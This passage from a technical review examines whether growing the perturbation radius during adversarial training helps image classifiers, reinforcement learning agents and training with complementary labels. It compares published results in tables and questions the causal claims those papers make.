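|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.0% / 31.8% | 12.4% / 3.7% | 7.3% / 3.6% |
| Pretrained, not robust | 64.7% / 39.9% | 53.3% / 19.7% | 42.0% / 13.3% |
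| Pretrained, robust | 75.9% / 48.4% | 65.7% / 26.6% | 60.1% / 19.8% |

Robust pretraining clearly helps, but even these results don't justify calling it "indispensable". Networks fine-tuned from a non-robust start reach between two thirds and four fifths of the robust accuracy of those fine-tuned from a robust start.

Hua and colleagues' argument is stronger for methods that train only a small part of the network. When they trained only the final layer of non-robust networks, robust accuracy stayed below 5%. A radius schedule is unlikely to change that, because the features below that layer stay as vulnerable as before. With LoRA, which trains small additions to some layers, Swin scored 0.29% on clean Caltech images and 0.28% under attack. Both figures are at chance level, which suggests that the network predicts the same class for nearly every image. A schedule might help there, but Ngnawé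 and colleagues leave such methods to future work.

The full fine-tuning results allow a more direct comparison between ConvNeXt networks with different pretraining. The non-robust networks use the schedule, and the robust one uses a fixed radius.

| Task and radius | ImageNet, not robust | CLIP, not robust | ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech, 4/255 | 89.4% / 61.5% | 81.2% / 52.7% | 85.2% / 67.1% |
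| Cars, 4/255 | 88.9% / 57.7% | 90.9% / 74.1% | 86.1% / 68.4% |
| Aircraft, 4/255 | 78.4% / 38.0% | 81.7% / 50.7% | 78.3% / 62.0% |
| Caltech, 8/255 | 85.0% / 41.8% | 76.5% / 37.2% | 79.8% / 49.9% |
| Aircraft, 8/255 | 75.0% / 28.8% | 79.2% / 34.5% | 74.7% / 48.0% |

The schedule removes the gap in clean accuracy for the ImageNet network, but its robust accuracy is still 6 to 24 points lower than with robust pretraining. On Cars, CLIP ConvNeXt beats the robustly pretrained network in both clean and robust accuracy, so robust pretraining is not always necessary. On Aircraft, robust pretraining still gives 11 to 14 points more robust accuracy than the better of the non-robust pretrained networks.

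The schedule is often a bad choice for a network that is already robust. On Aircraft and Cars at 4/255, it lowered the robust accuracy of all four robustly pretrained networks tested. For ConvNeXt on Aircraft, robust accuracy fell from 62.0% to 49.7%, while clean accuracy rose by 1.9 points. Even expected robustness sometimes fell. The clean phase probably erases robustness the network already had. When Hua and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a robust Swin network on clean Caltech images, its robust accuracy at 8/255 ended at 0.16%.

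*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which shares several authors with the scheduling paper, shows that non-robust networks can also do well at a fixed radius. It compares 40 pretrained networks at 4/255, each with two losses and separately tuned settings. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, a non-robust ConvNeXt trained with TRADES ranked first among the 80 combinations, and the best robustly pretrained network ranked ninth. Robustly pretrained networks took the top three places when fine-tuning lasted only five epochs or changed only the final layer. The ranking combines robustness at 4/255 with clean accuracy and robustness to other norms and ordinary image corruption.

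TRADES did better overall than standard adversarial training in that comparison. Its loss includes a term for clean images, which may let the network start learning the task immediately, even at the full radius. If so, TRADES offers some of the benefit of a clean phase without a schedule. Running TRADES with and without a growing radius on tasks where standard adversarial training stalls, such as Aircraft, would help test this.

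### Later work

Ngnawé and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR 2026, and no other group seems to have repeated the main comparison yet. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP at the much smaller radius of 1/255. It replaces the usual classification loss with one closer to CLIP's pretraining loss instead of changing the radius. Its full version averages 38.4% robust accuracy at 1/255 on datasets it did not train on. It is an open question whether keeping the pretraining loss would also prevent the late start at 4/255 or 8/255.

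## Reinforcement learning and indirect labels

In the image experiments so far, every training image had a correct label, so the attack had a clear target from the first step. A reinforcement learning agent receives rewards but no correct answers. Complementary labels give a classifier only one class that each image does not belong to. Early in both kinds of training, the network has learned little, so an attack computed from it can be badly aimed. In reinforcement learning, the attack can also spoil the training data, because the agent gathers its own experience. Growing the radius is common in reinforcement learning and kept training with complementary labels from failing, but the size of the radius may not be the main problem in either setting.

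### Agents that see altered observations

A reinforcement learning agent repeatedly observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, consider an attacker who changes what the agent observes but not the environment itself. Their example is a car with a slightly wrong position reading. It steers by the false position but moves from the true one, and may hit a wall. (The two lead authors also developed CROWN-IBP.)

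In Atari games, the perturbation radius limits the change to each pixel, as it does for images. In MuJoCo, a simulator of moving robots, it limits the change to normalized measurements of the robot's state, so the two radii are not comparable.

The most direct counterpart of PGD training is attacking the agent's observations while it gathers experience. Zhang and colleagues tried this with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, attacking either half or all of the training steps. Each cell below gives the average reward without an attack, then the lowest reward under five attacks. The last column shows their own method, SA-PPO.

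| Robot and radius | Ordinary PPO | Half of steps attacked | All steps attacked | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 6 / 4 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | −113 / −115 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 141 / 113 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

The agents attacked during training learned almost nothing, even when evaluated without an attack. The paper describes no radius schedule for these runs, so a ramp-up might have helped, but the failure has at least two other possible causes.

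One is the attack. PPO learns a value function, which predicts future reward from a state, and the training attack looked for a nearby observation with a low value. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this is the wrong target, because the attacker needs an observation that triggers a bad action in the true state. They also show how much a better value function can matter. An attack on a finished Hopper agent through an ordinary value function left it a reward of 2,757. When they trained the value function to be robust to small changes in the action, the same kind of attack cut the reward to 779. (That training used a ramp-up too, with the allowed change growing from zero.)

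The other possible cause is that an agent acting on false observations from the start mostly fails, so its training data contains few of the actions that earn a high reward. The experiment does not separate these causes.

Adversarial training also worked poorly at a pixel radius of 1/255, an eighth of the usual radius for CIFAR-10. In the game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an agent trained with attacks of this size on half its frames scored 10 without an attack and −21 with one.

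### Schedules for attacks in the loss

The state-adversarial (SA) methods let the agent gather experience from true observations and move the attack into the loss. For PPO, they add a penalty

$$\max_{\|\hat s-s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

where π gives the probability of each action, s is the true state, ŝ is the altered observation and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The radius $\varepsilon_t$ follows a schedule, and at zero the penalty vanishes. SA-DQN does something similar for DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and picks the highest. Its penalty discourages altered observations from changing that choice.

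*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes RADIAL-RL, which also gathers clean experience but builds its loss from provable bounds on the network's outputs. The table lists both groups' schedules in millions of steps. DDPG and A3C are also reinforcement learning algorithms, and ProcGen is a set of games with automatically generated levels.

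| Method | Clean | Ramp-up | At final radius | Final radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN, Atari | 1.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 1/255 |
| SA-PPO, Hopper and Walker2d | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.075 and 0.05 |
| SA-PPO, Humanoid | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.075 |
| SA-DDPG, MuJoCo | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 to 1.5 |
| RADIAL-DQN, Atari | 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 1/255 |
| RADIAL-A3C, Atari | 20 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 1/255 |
| RADIAL-PPO, ProcGen | 2.5 | 22.5 in total with the next phase | – | 1/255 |
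| RADIAL-PPO, MuJoCo | 1 | 3.1 in total with the next phase | – | 0.075 or 0.15 |

The RADIAL-PPO schedules begin with exponential growth, on ProcGen from a radius of $10^{-10}$, and then become linear.

Neither paper compares its schedule with a fixed radius. SA-PPO outperformed direct adversarial training, but it also used a different loss and different data, so its advantage cannot be attributed to the ramp-up.

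Evidence on the clean phase is also limited. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) describes ordinary training followed by adversarial phases as the common order, but SA-PPO worked without a clean phase. Oikarinen and colleagues found that starting from an agent that had already completed ordinary training generally helped on Atari. On ProcGen, it gave about the same results as training from scratch with a clean phase of 10%, so they chose the option that needed less compute. They give no figures for either comparison.

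The tightness of the bounds, by contrast, made a large difference at the same radius. On the Atari game BankHeist, SA-DQN scored 1,238 with fairly tight bounds. When Oikarinen and colleagues used plain interval bounds instead, it scored zero even without an attack. Training with their own loss and interval bounds gave a score of 1,350, so the failure came from combining loose bounds with the SA-DQN loss.

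### A learned adversary at the full radius

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains the adversary by reinforcement learning as well. The adversary sees the true state, chooses the perturbation and receives the negative of the agent's reward, so it can plan damage many steps ahead. Earlier attacks made simulated robots stop moving, while the learned adversary made them move backwards.

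Their training method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), repeats two stages:

1. Hold the agent fixed and train the adversary against it.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, let the agent gather experience under attack, and update the agent.

In reinforcement learning, the radius directly affects the agent's data. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, reimplemented ATLA with a radius schedule. The radius for the agent's experience grows from zero over the first 75% of 2 million steps, while the adversary trains at the full radius throughout. They write that the schedule is important for the agent's convergence and that the original implementation had none.

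No ablation supports this claim. The paper's ablations vary only parts of its new method, and the paper reports no ATLA run at a fixed radius. The original ATLA paper reported strong results, apparently without a schedule, so a ramp-up is probably not essential in every implementation.

With the schedule, the ATLA agents learned their tasks. Andam and colleagues then tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers and recorded its lowest reward.

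| Robot and radius | ATLA, no attack | ATLA, strongest attack | Advis, no attack | Advis, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 5,401 | 343 | 4,781 | 4,111 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,261 | 869 | 2,600 | 1,569 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 6,132 | 222 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

ATLA with a ramp-up converged but was not robust. The mismatch between the adversary's radius and the agent's may have contributed. For most of the run, the adversary trains with large perturbations, which are shrunk before the agent faces them, and the best large perturbation may not be the best small one once shrunk. The agent also faces the full radius only in the last quarter of training.

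Advis, the paper's own method, has a different reason for starting small. It estimates how much the agent would earn under attack from experience gathered without one. To do this, it weights the rewards by

$$\rho_t=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_k\mid s_k)},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that gathered the data and $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$ approximates the worst action probabilities an attacker could cause. If each ratio is 0.99, the weight after 100 steps is 0.37. If each is 0.9, the weight is about 0.00003, and the later rewards hardly count. Ratios above 1 can make the weights explode instead.

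A small early radius keeps the ratios near 1. Andam and colleagues expect the agent to become less sensitive to attacks as the radius grows, which should keep the weights usable. This is plausible, but they did not test Advis without the schedule. All the methods in their comparison used the same schedule, so the schedule cannot explain why Advis did best.

A ramp-up can also make early attacks too weak. In the SA penalty, the difference between the action probabilities is zero at the true observation. This is its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and an ordinary gradient attack cannot move away from that point. One version of the SA methods adds random noise to avoid this. According to Andam and colleagues, the original code scaled the noise wrongly, and at the tiny early radii the attack was nearly the same as plain gradient steps. Many later codebases inherited the error. Early ramp-up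 in runs with this code may therefore have been close to clean training. The versions that use provable bounds do not have this problem.

### Labels that rule out one class

A complementary label specifies a class that an image does not belong to, such as "not a 7" for a picture of a 3. Such labels can be cheaper to collect than ordinary ones, and a network can learn to classify clean images from them. *Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels* (2022) combines them with adversarial training. In its main setting, each image has one such label, drawn at random from the wrong classes.

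With K classes, a typical loss is

$$-(K-1)\log\sum_{j\ne\bar y}p_j,$$

where $\bar y$ is the class ruled out and $p_j$ is the network's probability for class j. An attack on this loss raises the probability of the ruled-out class, which need not lower that of the true one. Here is an invented example with ten classes:

| State of the image | "3" | "7" | Other classes | Complementary loss | Ordinary loss |
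|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60% | 5% | 35% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Attack that makes it more like a 7 | 60% | 15% | 25% | 1.46 | 0.51 |
| Attack that makes it look like an 8 | 10% | 5% | 85% | 0.46 | 2.30 |

The complementary loss rewards the first attack, which leaves the network's answer unchanged, but not the second, which fools it. The paper proves that maximizing one version of the loss, averaged over all possible complementary labels, produces the right attack, but with only one label per image the attacker solves a different problem.

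Measurements on Kuzushiji, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes, fit this account. Attacks built on complementary labels differed greatly from those built on true labels and did less to lower the probability of the true class. Gradients for different images in a batch pointed in almost unrelated directions, and first-layer gradients nearly vanished early in training. The paper compares the vanishing gradients to the dead neurons that Liu and colleagues linked to large radii.

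But the radius was not too large in itself. At a fixed radius of 0.3, the outcome on Kuzushiji depended on the labels:

| Labels in adversarial training at a fixed radius of 0.3 | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|
| One complementary label per image | 26.9% |
| Several complementary labels per image | 68.9% |
| Labels predicted by a network trained on clean images | 82.9% |
| True labels | 90.0% |

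The first two rows use the loss above. Six other complementary losses gave between 10% and 33% with one label per image. The third row is a two-stage baseline that first learns from complementary labels without attacks, then relabels the training set and trains a new network adversarially. This baseline needs no ramp-up, which is strong evidence that poor labels caused most of the difficulty.

### Growing the radius and the step size together

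The paper's own method trains a single network in one run. On Kuzushiji, it starts with 10 clean epochs, followed by a 50-epoch cosine ramp-up to a radius of 0.3 and 40 epochs at that radius. The attack always takes 40 steps, and the step size grows in proportion to the radius, from zero to 0.01. On CIFAR-10, the clean phase, the ramp-up and the final phase at 8/255 last 40 epochs each.

Over the same period, the loss gradually shifts from the summed probability of all classes not ruled out to the probability of the single most likely one, as determined by a running average of the network's own predictions. The attack's target therefore improves as its radius grows.

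The paper tested the two parts separately on Kuzushiji:

| Training with one complementary label per image | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 32.7% | 26.9% | 18.8% |
| Predicted labels only | 57.8% | 53.1% | 39.7% |
| Growing radius only | 91.3% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| Both | 91.6% | 85.9% | 68.8% |

Results varied by 20 to 30 points between runs without a growing radius, and by less than one point with it. The growing radius also made the other six losses work, and they reached 74% to 83% under PGD. The comparison with the first row probably overstates the effect of the ramp-up, because the scheduled runs also had a clean phase.

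On CIFAR-10, the growing radius alone helped little, and most of the improvement came from the predicted labels. The full method reached 40.3% under AutoAttack, only 1.4 points more than the two-stage baseline. The paper attributes the difference between the datasets to the small network used for Kuzushiji and to the difficulty of CIFAR-10.

Another experiment, on Kuzushiji without the clean phase, shows why the pace of the ramp-up matters. With a 50-epoch ramp-up, the accuracy of the predicted labels rose from 13% in the first epoch to 90% in the tenth, when the radius was 0.029. With a 10-epoch ramp-up, the radius reached 0.029 in the second epoch, when the labels were still only 13% correct, and they never improved. Whether this radius did harm thus depended on what the network had already learned. In the main experiments, final accuracy hardly depended on the length of the ramp-up, perhaps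 because the clean phase had already given the network time to learn useful labels.

A final variant kept the step size at 0.01 and increased the number of steps with the radius. It needs less computation and performed about as well on average, but some runs became unstable. The paper suggests that large gradient variance at large radii caused the instability. However, both versions use the same radius as each other at any given epoch, so that cannot be the whole explanation. The variant's attacks are coarser during the ramp-up. At a radius of 0.15 it takes 20 steps of 0.01 instead of 40 steps of 0.005, and at radii below 0.0075 it takes a single step, which is longer than the radius. Shaeiri and colleagues also scaled the number of steps on MNIST, and their networks trained successfully, but they used true labels.
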